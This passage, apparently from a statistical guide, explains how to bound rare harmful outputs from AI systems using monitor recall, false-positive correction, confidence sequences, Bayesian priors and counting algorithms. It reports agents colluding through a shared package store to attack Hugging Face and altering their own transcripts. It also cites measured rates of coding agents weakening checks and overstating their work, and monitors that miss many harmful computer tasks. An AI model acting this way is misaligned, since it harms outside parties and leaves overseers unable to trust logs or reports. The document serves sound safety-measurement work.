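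Theory also suggests that the planted set need not match the traffic in every respect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a language model marks answers as correct or incorrect, its measured error rates remain usable if the mix of cases changes, provided that its chance of error depends only on whether the answer is truly correct. For a monitor, this would mean that recall measured on a test set full of harmful outputs still applies when harm is one in two million. The condition is demanding because the monitor must be equally likely to catch every kind of harmful output.

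*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that monitors do not. Its benchmark, CUAHarm, has 52 tasks in which a language model controls a computer to do something malicious, such as disabling a firewall or installing a backdoor, and 52 ordinary malicious prompts, such as requests for drug recipes. Nine language models attempted these tasks, and four of them also served as monitors. A task counted as detected if the monitor flagged it at any step.

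| Monitor | Malicious computer tasks detected | Ordinary malicious prompts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72% | 91% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 94% |
| Average | 77% | 94% |

The percentages are averages over the nine monitored models. Without access to the monitored model's reasoning, average detection on the computer tasks fell to about 65%, though that comparison excluded tasks that a model refused immediately. Summarising individual actions before judging them improved detection, as a later section describes.

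A developer who planted only ordinary malicious prompts could therefore measure a recall of 94% for a monitor that catches 77% of the harm in computer tasks. If all the harm in the running example came from such tasks, the monitor would catch about 38 of the 50. The developer would then divide 38 by 0.94 and estimate H at about 40.

CUAHarm's figures do not transfer directly to other monitors. All four monitors tested are models from 2024 and 2025 that newer ones have since replaced. The tasks are malicious requests, which the monitored model sometimes refused, so the figures measure detection of malicious tasks more than detection of harmful outputs. The results also do not include a false-positive rate, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%.

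Recall may also change when the developer replaces the monitored model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which the same judges graded two models' answers to the same questions. Fiedler measured each judge by Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. On mathematics questions the values were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52. Using one set of error rates for both models can make the better model appear worse, with a confidence interval that appears to rule out the correct ranking. Fiedler concludes that developers should check a judge on each model before reusing its error rates. It makes sense to check a monitor in the same way after each release of a new model.

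Cases that people report independently can also be used to test a monitor's recall. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, OpenAI ran a monitor for five months over tens of millions of its own coding agents' sessions, and the monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reported cases. Catching 10 of 10 supports a recall of at least 74% at 95% confidence, while catching 100 of 100 supports at least 97%. Recall may also be lower on unreported cases, because employees tend to report what they notice, and conspicuous misbehaviour may be easier for a monitor to catch. The monitor raised no alerts at its highest severity level, but that does not bound the number of severe cases unless its recall on them is known.

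The sample of unflagged outputs is a check on the planted cases. If the month also contained 1,000 harmful outputs in a language that the classifier cannot read, the classifier could still catch all 30 planted cases if they were in English, and the bound of 57 would be far too low. A sample of 100,000 unflagged outputs would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of the 1,000. If the month contained only 50 such outputs, the chance would be about 5%.

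### Correcting for false positives

Some monitors skip human review and report the share of outputs that the classifier flags. In the running example, the classifier flags about 100,045 outputs, roughly 2,000 times the number that are harmful. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed in 1978 for screening tests, is meant to remove the false positives.

Let r be the classifier's recall, e its false-positive rate and q the share of outputs it flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by adding the flags from the two kinds of output. Harmful outputs contribute rp and harmless ones contribute e(1 − p), so

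q = rp + e(1 − p), which gives p = (q − e)/(r − e).

The running example has q = 0.00100045, e = 0.001 and r = 0.9. The formula gives p = 5 × 10⁻⁷, which matches the 50 harmful outputs in the log. But it subtracts two numbers that differ by less than one part in 2,000, so a small error in the developer's estimate of e changes the result greatly. If the estimate is 0.101% instead of 0.1%, the formula gives about −1,060 harmful outputs, and if it is 0.099%, about 1,160.

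The same error would matter much less if harm were more common. Misjudging e by 0.001 percentage points changes the estimate of p by only about 1% when p is 0.1%, but by about 22 times the true value when p is one in two million.

Lee and colleagues also account for the uncertainty in the measured error rates. When the flags and error rates come from independent samples, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

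[Var(q̂) + p² Var(r̂) + (1 − p)² Var(ê)] / (r − e)².

For rare harm, p² is so small that uncertainty about recall hardly affects the estimate of H, while uncertainty about the false-positive rate affects it almost in full. If the developer estimates e from a million outputs that people have confirmed to be harmless, the standard deviation of the estimate of H is about 3,500. Reducing it to 25 would take about 20 billion confirmed outputs, 200 times as many as the log contains. Even if e were known exactly, chance variation in the number of false flags would leave a standard deviation of about 350.

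The formula also becomes unstable when the classifier barely distinguishes harmful outputs from harmless ones. The denominator, r − e, is Youden's J, and Fiedler notes that the variance grows as 1/J². In the running example J is 0.899, so the denominator adds little variance. The estimate is unreliable there because p is 2,000 times smaller than the false-positive rate. Higher recall would not fix this, but having people read the flagged outputs removes most of the false positives.

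Pinterest normally publishes its uncorrected figure, but applies the correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. At a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, about half of the flags are wrong and the uncorrected figure is 90% too high. Pinterest therefore designs its prompts mainly to reduce false positives and measures error rates on random subsamples of the same traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* warns that a more convenient test set can misstate those rates if widely viewed or high-risk items are harder to judge.

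### Published estimates of rare behaviour

Published figures for AI systems usually come from language-model judges, whose designers must decide which kind of error to reduce. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 sessions from its authors' own coding agents and the public dataset SWE-chat. Claude Opus 5 judged whether an agent had weakened the checks on its work without permission, or had made its work sound more complete than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each verdict of severe misbehaviour and could overturn it. The study found severe cases of weakened checks in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overstatement in 1.8%.

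The second model reduces false positives, but it cannot recover cases the first one missed. If each model keeps 90% of the real cases it receives, the two together keep about 81%. The published rates could therefore be too low, even if every remaining case is real.

OpenAI's 2025 figures concern much rarer events. These events are signs of distress among ChatGPT users, not harmful outputs, but OpenAI faced the same difficulty in measuring their frequency.

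| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI calls these initial estimates and says they may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change. The categories overlap, and small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers. The company also accepts some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

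OpenAI's estimate for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania is also one in 10,000, or 0.01%. If that were the true rate, a detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 90 real cases and 1,000 false ones in every million messages. It would therefore flag 0.109% of messages, about 11 times the true rate. A detector with 90% recall that flagged only 0.01% of messages could have a false-positive rate no higher than 0.01%, and even then its flags could all be false. OpenAI's post does not give its detector's error rates, so readers cannot tell how many of the messages counted in the 0.01% estimate are real cases.

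## Correlated outputs, repeated checks and bounds on future behaviour

Harmful outputs are often correlated, meaning that one harmful output makes others more likely. A user who finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is likely to use it again, and may share it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists similar causes in other software: inputs that trigger a failure tend to follow one another, a first failure can corrupt the program's internal state, and operating conditions can grow steadily harsher. The effect of correlation on a bound depends on the source of the bound's randomness.

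### Finished logs and future outputs

Correlation between outputs does not affect a bound on H from a finished log as long as the monitor draws outputs individually, because the only randomness is in the draw. Suppose all 50 harmful outputs in the running example occurred within one hour. If the monitor instead read seven whole hours chosen at random from the month's 720, it would cover about 1% of the log but miss the harmful hour 99% of the time.

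A bound on p has to account for whether the harmful outputs occurred independently or in bursts. If the 50 outputs occurred independently, a complete count gives the limit on p calculated earlier, about 63 per 100 million. If they came in five bursts of ten, the log contains only five independent events. The upper limit on the expected number of bursts is 10.5, which allows about 105 harmful outputs per 100 million. If all 50 came in a single burst, the limit is 4.74 bursts, or 237 outputs per 100 million. Both burst limits assume that future bursts will be the same size as those observed.

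### Sampling whole conversations or accounts

Reviewers often prefer to read whole conversations, because they need the context to judge a reply. This makes the sample less informative if harmful outputs cluster. Survey statisticians measure the loss by the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of outputs in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two outputs in the same cluster. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of individually drawn outputs that would give the same precision.

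Suppose the month's log consists of 5 million conversations with 20 outputs each, and the 50 harmful outputs fall in five conversations, ten in each. When harm is this rare, ρ is approximately the chance that another output from the same conversation is harmful, given that one is. Here, 9 of the other 19 outputs are harmful, so ρ is about 0.47 and the design effect is 1 + 19 × 9/19 = 10. A random sample of 50,000 conversations therefore contains a million outputs but provides only as much information about the rate as 100,000 outputs drawn individually.

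Large clusters can produce a larger design effect even when ρ is small. If the log instead consists of 100,000 accounts with 1,000 outputs each, and one account produced all 50 harmful outputs, ρ is only 0.049 but the design effect is 50.

| What the monitor draws (1% of the log) | Design effect | Chance of missing all 50 | 95% bound on H after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual outputs | 1 | 60% | 298 |
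| Conversations of 20, five of them affected | 10 | 95% | About 6,000 |
| Accounts of 1,000, one of them affected | 50 | 99% | About 300,000 |

The bounds in the last column are large because a clean sample provides no information about ρ. The sample bounds the number of affected conversations at 298, but every output in those conversations could be harmful. A monitor can avoid such large bounds by sampling individual outputs, reading the surrounding conversation for context, and counting only the sampled outputs.

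### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, describes how the failure spread. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Many agents, usually ones whose tasks were impossible by mistake, looked for a way to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and one agent set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents joined the board, of which about 700 took part in the attack.

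In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she began the investigation expecting something smaller, such as a few agents that had each escaped separately. The usual bound on p similarly assumes that agents behave independently. If an evaluator had earlier watched 10,000 agents without seeing an attack, the bound would put the attack rate at no more than 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 1,200 agents would include 0.36 attackers on average, and a group of 700 would be practically impossible.

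Agents that share an environment are closer to a single trial than to many independent ones. At 95% confidence, one clean run of 10,000 such agents only limits the chance that the next run fails to 1 − 0.05 = 95%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 independent clean runs.

The incident also exposed a weakness in the argument for random sampling, which assumes that the log is accurate. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the recorded command differed from the one the agent had run. All the alterations METR saw were small. Random selection protects a count from correlated failures, but it cannot recover events that were recorded incorrectly.

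### Repeated checks at a fixed confidence level

Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of falling below the true value, so a developer who publishes one every month takes that risk twelve times a year. If the twelve checks are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate is up to

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

The chance reaches this level only if the true rate each month is just above the bound that a clean sample would give. In the running example the chance is zero, because a million reads cannot give a bound below 300 per 100 million.

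The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed chance of error among the checks. To keep the chance of any false certificate in a year at or below 5%, the developer allows a 0.05/12, or 0.42%, chance of error in each monthly check. The upper bound after a clean sample rises from 3.00/n to 5.48/n, so after a million clean reads the developer can certify a rate of at most 548 harmful outputs per 100 million, instead of 300. To restore the original limit, the developer must read 83% more outputs. The correction is valid even if the checks are correlated.

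The same problem arises when a developer tries several monitoring thresholds and keeps the one with the best result. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) handles this by dividing the permitted error equally among the candidate thresholds.

Bonferroni's equal shares require the developer to know the number of checks in advance. A developer who doesn't know this number can instead allow an error of α/(k(k + 1)) at check k. These allowances never add up to more than α, but they shrink quickly. By the twelfth check, the bound after a clean sample is 8.05/n.

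### Bounds that allow inspection at any time

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one after each output, with at most an α chance that any of them is ever wrong. So the monitor can check the results and stop at any time. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) explains that most, if not all, methods for constructing these sequences rely on an inequality Jean Ville published in 1939. In gambling terms, someone who starts with one unit of money, never goes into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α units. For α = 5%, that is 20 units.

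To test the claim that p is at least p₀, the monitor places imaginary bets that each output will be harmless, at odds that would be fair if p were exactly p₀. Let X be 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. If the monitor bets everything each time, its wealth after n outputs is the product of

(1 − X)/(1 − p₀)

over all of them. The expected value of each factor is 1 if p equals p₀ and less than 1 if p is higher. If the claim is true, the wealth therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, and the monitor can reject the claim when it does.

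After n harmless outputs the wealth is (1 − p₀)^(−n). For the developer's target of 5 in 10 million, it reaches 20 after about 6.0 million reads, exactly the number the one-time test needs. The monitor can check the result after every read without needing extra clean reads, since the wealth cannot reach 20 sooner.

The first harmful output multiplies the wealth by zero, and no later bet can restore it, so the bound stays where it was. If the first failure comes after 2 million clean reads, about the average in the running example, the upper limit on p remains about 150 per 100 million however much more the monitor reads.

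A more cautious gambler bets only a fraction b of the current wealth. A harmless output then multiplies the wealth by 1 + bp₀/(1 − p₀), and a harmful one multiplies it by 1 − b. A higher fraction makes the wealth grow faster if no outputs are harmful, while a lower one preserves more of it after each harmful output. The best fraction is not known in advance, so mixture methods divide the initial stake among many fractions and add up the winnings. The table shows the number of reads needed to certify the target of 5 in 10 million when the stake is spread evenly over all fractions from 0 to 1.

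| Harmful outputs found | One-time test, with this number allowed in advance | Betting everything | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 million | 6.0 million | 9.0 million |
| 1 | 9.5 million | Never | 13.7 million |
| 2 | 12.6 million | Never | 17.7 million |
| 5 | 21.0 million | Never | 28.2 million |

The mixture requires reviewers to read 34% to 50% more than the one-time test does, but the developer no longer has to choose the number of permitted failures in advance. A system that produces harmful outputs at a tenth of the target rate often fails the one-time, zero-hit test, but it will almost certainly pass eventually under the mixture if reviewers keep reading.

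Some confidence sequences are much less suitable for rare events. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which has to work for every possible rate. After n samples, its margin on each side of the observed rate is

√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/α)/(2n)).

With a million clean reads, this gives an upper limit of about 183,000 harmful outputs per 100 million, compared with 451 for the even mixture. The paper is about the rate of hallucinations on a single prompt, which may be high enough for the margin to be useful.

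*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) instead sets its bets from a running estimate of the rate. Those bets do not depend on p₀, so a single game can test every candidate rate. But the estimate initially gives weight to rates near one half, and part of the stake goes on rates far too high for severe harm. After a million clean reads, the upper limit on the rate would be about 1,050 per 100 million.

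The wealth at any point is an e-value, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim under test is true. The developer can multiply e-values from successive months, provided each is valid given what came before. With the everything-or-nothing bet, a million clean reads multiply the wealth by 1.65. Six clean months raise it to just above 20, which lets the developer certify the target if the rate has stayed the same throughout.

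These methods also work for a finished log. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) uses bets to audit a fixed set of records, so the auditor can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Because the auditor chooses the records at random, the bound is valid even if their errors are correlated.

### When the model, users or attackers change

Betting methods do not need independent outputs. *On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences* (2026) assumes only that the expected value of the next observation, given all earlier ones, stays constant. Bursts of harm violate this condition because harm is more likely during a burst than between bursts. A monitor checking outputs as they arrive can therefore build up enough wealth in a quiet spell to certify a rate that the next burst will exceed.

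*Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) allows the expected value to change, and bounds its average over the observations so far. For a monitor, this would be the average rate of harm over past outputs, which can differ greatly from the current rate. Suppose a developer reads a million outputs a month for a year and finds no harm. Pooling the 12 million outputs gives an upper limit of 25 per 100 million. If the rate was close to zero for 11 months and then rose to 100 per 100 million, the final month's sample would still have a 37% chance of containing no harm. The pooled bound would then be a quarter of the current rate.

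The usual remedy is a window, which discards evidence from before some date. Discarding reads raises the bound, which after a clean sample is inversely proportional to the number of reads kept. With a three-month window, the developer's limit rises from 25 to 100 per 100 million. If a new model arrives every month and only its own outputs count, the limit is 300 per 100 million.

*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) restarts its test when it detects a change, and gives each restart a new allowance for error. A developer could allow 2.5% for the first model and halve the allowance for each later model, which keeps the total below 5%. For the third model, the bound after a sample of n outputs with none harmful would be 5.08/n, instead of the 3.00/n that the full 5% would give.

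Detecting the change is difficult when harm is rare. If the rate in the running example doubled, the expected number of harmful outputs in a sample of a million would rise only from 0.5 to 1. Restarting after known events, such as releasing a model or opening a service to a new group of users, makes more sense. Attackers who adapt to safeguards are harder to handle this way, because they may change their methods without any visible event.

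A change in the mix of users can invalidate a bound even if the model stays the same. Suppose a sample of one million outputs contains no harmful ones, and 1% of the sample comes from users of one language. The overall bound is 300 harmful outputs per 100 million, but all of these could come from that group, at a rate of 3 in 10,000. If the group grows to 20% of traffic, the overall bound has to rise to about 6,000 per 100 million.

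Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, address a similar problem in machine-learning components such as the vision system of a car. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate record of successes and failures for each. A new observation updates only the situations in which it may have occurred. They weight the results by how often they expect each situation to occur. In experiments with an object detector, they found poor performance and missing data in particular situations, problems that were not visible in a single overall rate. But dividing a sample of rare events into many situations leaves little evidence in each, which loosens the bounds.

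Repairs create another difficulty. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, note that engineers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the failure data obsolete. The remaining data contain no catastrophic failures and can make the robot look safer than it is. A developer who fixes a weakness in a language model faces the same problem. If reviewers read 5 million clean outputs, then one harmful one, and then another million clean outputs after the repair, the data from after the repair contain no harmful outputs.

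| Evidence counted | Upper limit per 100 million | What the developer must assume about the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Only the million reads after the repair | 300 | Nothing |
| All 6 million reads, including the failure | 79 | It did not make the overall rate worse |
| All 6 million reads, without the failure | 50 | It removed that kind of failure and added no other harm |

### The mileage argument and conservative Bayesian inference

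Developers of self-driving cars have confronted these problems for longer. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, published by the research organisation RAND, asked how far such cars must drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At 95% confidence, the required distance is

n = ln(1 − 0.95)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

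A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate as low as that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence that the cars are safe.

The calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a mailing-list discussion in which Lorenzo Strigini, a software-reliability researcher, accepts the conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. Strigini helped develop conservative Bayesian inference, the method described earlier for combining a partial prior belief with a clean sample.

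If the assessor starts with probability θ that p is no higher than an engineering goal ε, the least favourable prior puts θ at ε and the rest just above the target p₀. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence that p is below p₀ after n clean trials is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues applied this formula to RAND's example, assuming the goal was a car 100 times safer than a human driver. If an assessor starts out 90% sure that the car meets this goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million.

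The method can also use evidence from one version of a car to assess the next. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. The new version then needs to drive 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, the new version needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor no longer has the original 90% confidence in the goal, only a weaker belief that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

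These calculations still treat the miles as independent. Salako and Zhao dropped that assumption and used a model in which one failure can make another more likely immediately afterwards. They found that if an assessor gives any probability to such clustering, a long enough run of tests without failures lowers confidence in the bound.

Suppose a developer is 80% sure that the failure probability p is at most 1 in 100 million, but gives a 5% probability to an extreme form of clustering, in which p is just above the target of 5 in 10 million and the system either fails every time or never fails during a test. Clean outputs quickly become strong evidence against the system being unsafe with independent failures, but they are almost no evidence against it being unsafe with extreme clustering. Confidence that p is below the target peaks at about 93% after some 10 million consecutive clean outputs,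 then falls to 85% after 100 million, because even a system with p equal to 1 in 100 million would probably have failed by then.

Salako and Zhao found an exception for systems simple enough that they might contain no faults, such as some nuclear protection software. If the developer's 80% belief were that p is exactly zero, confidence would keep rising towards 94%. They also found that seeing some failures can leave an assessor more confident than seeing none, because isolated failures are evidence against extreme clustering. A suspiciously long run without failures may also have other causes, such as tests that are too easy or a judge that misses failures.

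A critic can object that the result of conservative Bayesian inference depends mostly on the prior. Two assessors may need 69 million or 476 million miles for the same car, depending on what they believed before testing. The 90% belief is also strong, since it is a belief that the car is 100 times safer than the level the test is meant to establish.

Zhao and colleagues reply that a conventional complete prior matters just as much when failures are few, and adds assumptions the assessor cannot justify. Their method also never certifies a rate below the engineering goal, however long the system runs without failure. The prior should come from evidence, such as how often similar systems with similar verification met their goals.

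Solving the formula for θ shows how much a claim depends on the initial belief. With a million clean reads and the same goal of 1 in 100 million, a developer who wants to be 95% sure that p is below 5 in 10 million must have been about 92% sure, before reading anything, that the system met the goal.

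## Frequency summaries: Misra–Gries, Space-Saving and Count-Min

The bounds so far depend on people reading some of the outputs. A frequency summary instead processes every output and counts them by key, so no harmful output is left out by chance. Its counts are equally valid whether harmful outputs arrive singly or in bursts.

The simplest way to count by key is to give each key its own counter. If the keys are ten harm categories chosen in advance, ten counters give exact totals. This stops working when nobody can list the keys beforehand. A monitor that counts every phrase in every output, to find any that recur suspiciously often, may encounter billions of distinct phrases and run out of memory. Network engineers have the same problem with Internet routers, which handle traffic from more addresses than they have room to count. With limited memory, the monitor can only estimate how often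 a key occurred.

In the running example, suppose each output has one key and the 50 harmful outputs share a key that no harmless output has, such as a particular phrase. An upper bound on that key's count is then an upper bound on H.

### Misra–Gries

The Misra–Gries algorithm uses k counters, each of which holds one key and a number. It treats each output as follows:

1. If the output's key already has a counter, add 1 to that counter.
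2. If it has none but a counter is free, assign the free counter to the key and set it to 1.
3. If it has none and no counter is free, subtract 1 from every counter and free any that reach zero. The new output gets no counter.

The estimate for a key is the value of its counter, or zero if it has no counter. Bose, Kranakis and colleagues, in *Bounds for Frequency Estimation of Packet Streams*, compare the counters to buckets, each holding balls of one colour. When a ball arrives that matches no bucket, and no bucket is empty, the algorithm discards it and one ball from every bucket.

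The table follows a stream of eight outputs with the keys A B A C A B A D, using two counters.

| Key of the new output | Step | Counters afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | A 1 |
| B | 2 | A 1, B 1 |
| A | 1 | A 2, B 1 |
| C | 3 | A 1 |
| A | 1 | A 2 |
| B | 2 | A 2, B 1 |
| A | 1 | A 3, B 1 |
| D | 3 | A 2 |

A occurred four times, B twice, and C and D once each, but the algorithm ends with an estimate of two for A and zero for the others.

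The estimate is never too high, because a key's counter rises only when that key occurs. It can be too low only because of step 3, which either subtracts an earlier occurrence of the key or discards a new one. A single run never does both to the same key, because a key whose new occurrence is discarded has no counter to subtract from. Each run therefore adds at most one to any key's undercount.

It remains to limit the number of runs, d. Each run removes k + 1 occurrences from the record: one from each of the k counters, and the one that has just arrived. The stream contains only N occurrences, so d is at most N/(k + 1). Therefore

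true count − N/(k + 1) ≤ estimate ≤ true count.

Once the stream has ended, the counters themselves give a tighter bound. Let C be the sum of the counters. Every occurrence is either still in a counter or among those that step 3 removed, so C = N − (k + 1)d. Rearranging gives

d = (N − C)/(k + 1).

In the example this bound is (8 − 2)/3 = 2, compared with 8/3 from the general formula. So A occurred between two and four times, and every other key occurred at most twice. A smaller bound would have been wrong here, because the estimates for A and B are both too low by exactly two.

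*Finding Repeated Elements* (Misra and Gries, 1982) presents a way to find every value that fills more than a given share of a list. It extends a method by Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore that uses a single counter to find a majority value. Misra and Gries were interested in which values still had counters at the end, and they suggested a second pass over the data to count those values exactly. According to Cormode's *Misra-Gries Summaries*, the original paper did not study how accurate the counters were, and Bose and colleagues later supplied the bound. Many accounts, including Cormode's, define k as one more than the number of counters, which makes the bound N/k.

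### Space-Saving

Metwally, Agrawal and El Abbadi designed Space-Saving (*Efficient Computation of Frequent and Top-k Elements in Data Streams*) for online advertising companies that need to know which users click most often. It differs from Misra–Gries only in step 3. When a new key arrives and no counter is free, the algorithm reassigns the smallest counter to the new key and adds 1 to its value. It also records the counter's old value, which is the maximum overestimate of the new key's count.

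With the same stream and two counters, the result is quite different.

| Key of the new output | Counters afterwards |
|---|---|
| A | A 1 |
| B | A 1, B 1 |
| A | A 2, B 1 |
| C | A 2, C 2 |
| A | A 3, C 2 |
| B | A 3, B 3 |
| A | A 4, B 3 |
| D | A 4, D 4 |

D occurred once, but its estimate is 4 because it took over a counter that already stood at 3. The recorded excess of 3 means that D occurred between one and four times. A has kept its counter from the start, so its excess is zero and its estimate of 4 is exact.

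A stored key's estimate is never below its true count, and an absent key has never occurred more than s times, where s is the smallest counter, or zero while any counter is free. Both bounds hold at the start. When a key loses its counter, its estimate equals s, so it has occurred at most s times. That bound stays valid while the key is absent, because s never falls and the key would regain a counter if it occurred again. If the key returns, its estimate starts at s + 1, which covers its earlier occurrences and the new one.

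The smallest counter, s, is at most N/k, because each output adds exactly 1 to the sum of the k counters, which therefore equals N. In the example, s equals this limit, 8/2 = 4. The counters therefore show only that B and C occurred at most four times each, although B occurred twice and C once.

The order of arrival also affects the bound on absent keys. Metwally and colleagues give an example in which two counters process the same four outputs in different orders. The order X Z Y Y leaves a smallest counter of 1, while X Y Y Z leaves a smallest counter of 2 and so gives a looser bound.

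Misra–Gries and Space-Saving hold the same information. In the example, Space-Saving with three counters ends with A at 4, B at 2 and D at 2. Subtracting the smallest count from all three leaves A at 2 and the others at zero, which is the Misra–Gries result with two counters. Cormode reports that this correspondence holds for every stream, so a monitor can run either algorithm and convert the result.

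Cormode also notes that, in comparisons on real data, Space-Saving's upper estimates tend to be closer to the true counts than Misra–Gries's lower estimates. Holland (2025), in *An Iconic Heavy Hitter Algorithm Made Private*, describes Space-Saving as the state of the art in practice. These findings concern typical errors, mostly for common keys, and do not improve the worst-case bound that a safety certificate has to rely on.

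### Lossy Counting

In *Approximate Frequency Counts over Data Streams*, Manku and Motwani (2002) fix the permitted error and let the amount of memory vary. Their algorithm, Lossy Counting, divides the stream into buckets of 1/ε outputs, where ε is the permitted error as a share of N. When a key without an entry appears, the algorithm creates one with a count of 1 and records Δ, the number of buckets that have already ended. Δ is also the largest number of earlier occurrences that the count could have missed. At the end of each bucket, the algorithm deletes every entry whose count plus Δ is no greater than the number of buckets so far.

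The count is never too high and is too low by at most εN. In the eight-output stream with buckets of three, Lossy Counting ends with an exact count of 4 for A and a count of 1 for D, with a Δ of 2. It has deleted B and C, so each can have occurred at most twice.

The deletion rule tends to drop keys that occur rarely but steadily. With ε at one in a million, the running example has 100 buckets of a million outputs. If the 50 harmful outputs are spread evenly, one arrives in every second bucket, and the algorithm deletes its entry when that bucket ends. At the end of the month the key is absent, so the summary guarantees only that it occurred at most 100 times. If all 50 had arrived during the sixtieth bucket, the entry would still be there, with a count of 50 and a Δ of 59. Memory use also depends on the order of the outputs. The worst-case limit is about (1/ε) ln(εN) entries, or close to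 5 million here.

### Count-Min

Count-Min, described in *An Improved Data Stream Summary* (Cormode and Muthukrishnan, 2003), stores no keys. It keeps a table with d rows and w columns, and every cell starts at zero. Each row has its own hash function, a rule that turns any key into a column number. The rule scatters different keys across the columns as if at random, but always sends the same key to the same column.

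When an output arrives, the algorithm finds its key's column in each row and adds 1 to those d cells. To estimate a key's count, it looks up the same d cells and takes the smallest value.

Here is the eight-output stream in a table of two rows and three columns, with one possible choice of hash functions.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 (A) | 3 (B and D) | 1 (C) |
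| Row 2 | 5 (A and D) | 3 (B and C) | 0 |

A shares a cell with D in row 2 but has a cell to itself in row 1, so its estimate is the smaller value, 4, which is correct. C's estimate of 1 is also correct. B shares a cell in both rows, so its estimate is 3 instead of 2, and D's estimate is 3 instead of 1. A key that never occurred can also have a positive estimate. For example, the estimate for a new key E would be 3 if the hash functions sent it to column 1 in row 1 and column 2 in row 2.

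Every occurrence of a key adds 1 to each of the key's cells, and nothing ever lowers a cell. Each of those cells, including the smallest, is therefore at least as large as the true count, so this half of the guarantee holds with certainty.

The other half concerns how far the estimate can exceed the true count. To keep the excess within εN except with probability δ, Cormode and Muthukrishnan choose

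w = e/ε and d = ln(1/δ),

both rounded up, where e is about 2.718. The proof has three steps.

1. In any one row, another key lands in the same cell with a probability of at most 1/w. The expected excess in that cell is therefore at most N/w, which is at most εN/e.
2. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative has at most a 1/c chance of reaching c times its average. With c equal to e, the excess in one row has at most a 1/e chance of being above εN.
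3. The final estimate exceeds the true count by more than εN only if this happens in every row. The algorithm draws the rows' hash functions independently, so the probability is at most (1/e)^d, which is at most δ.

The number e appears because it makes the table smallest. Lecture notes from the University of Utah, *Frequency Approximation*, use 2 instead, with a width of 2/ε and a depth of log₂(1/δ). For ε of one in a million and δ of 0.67%, this version needs 16 million cells, compared with 13.6 million for the original.

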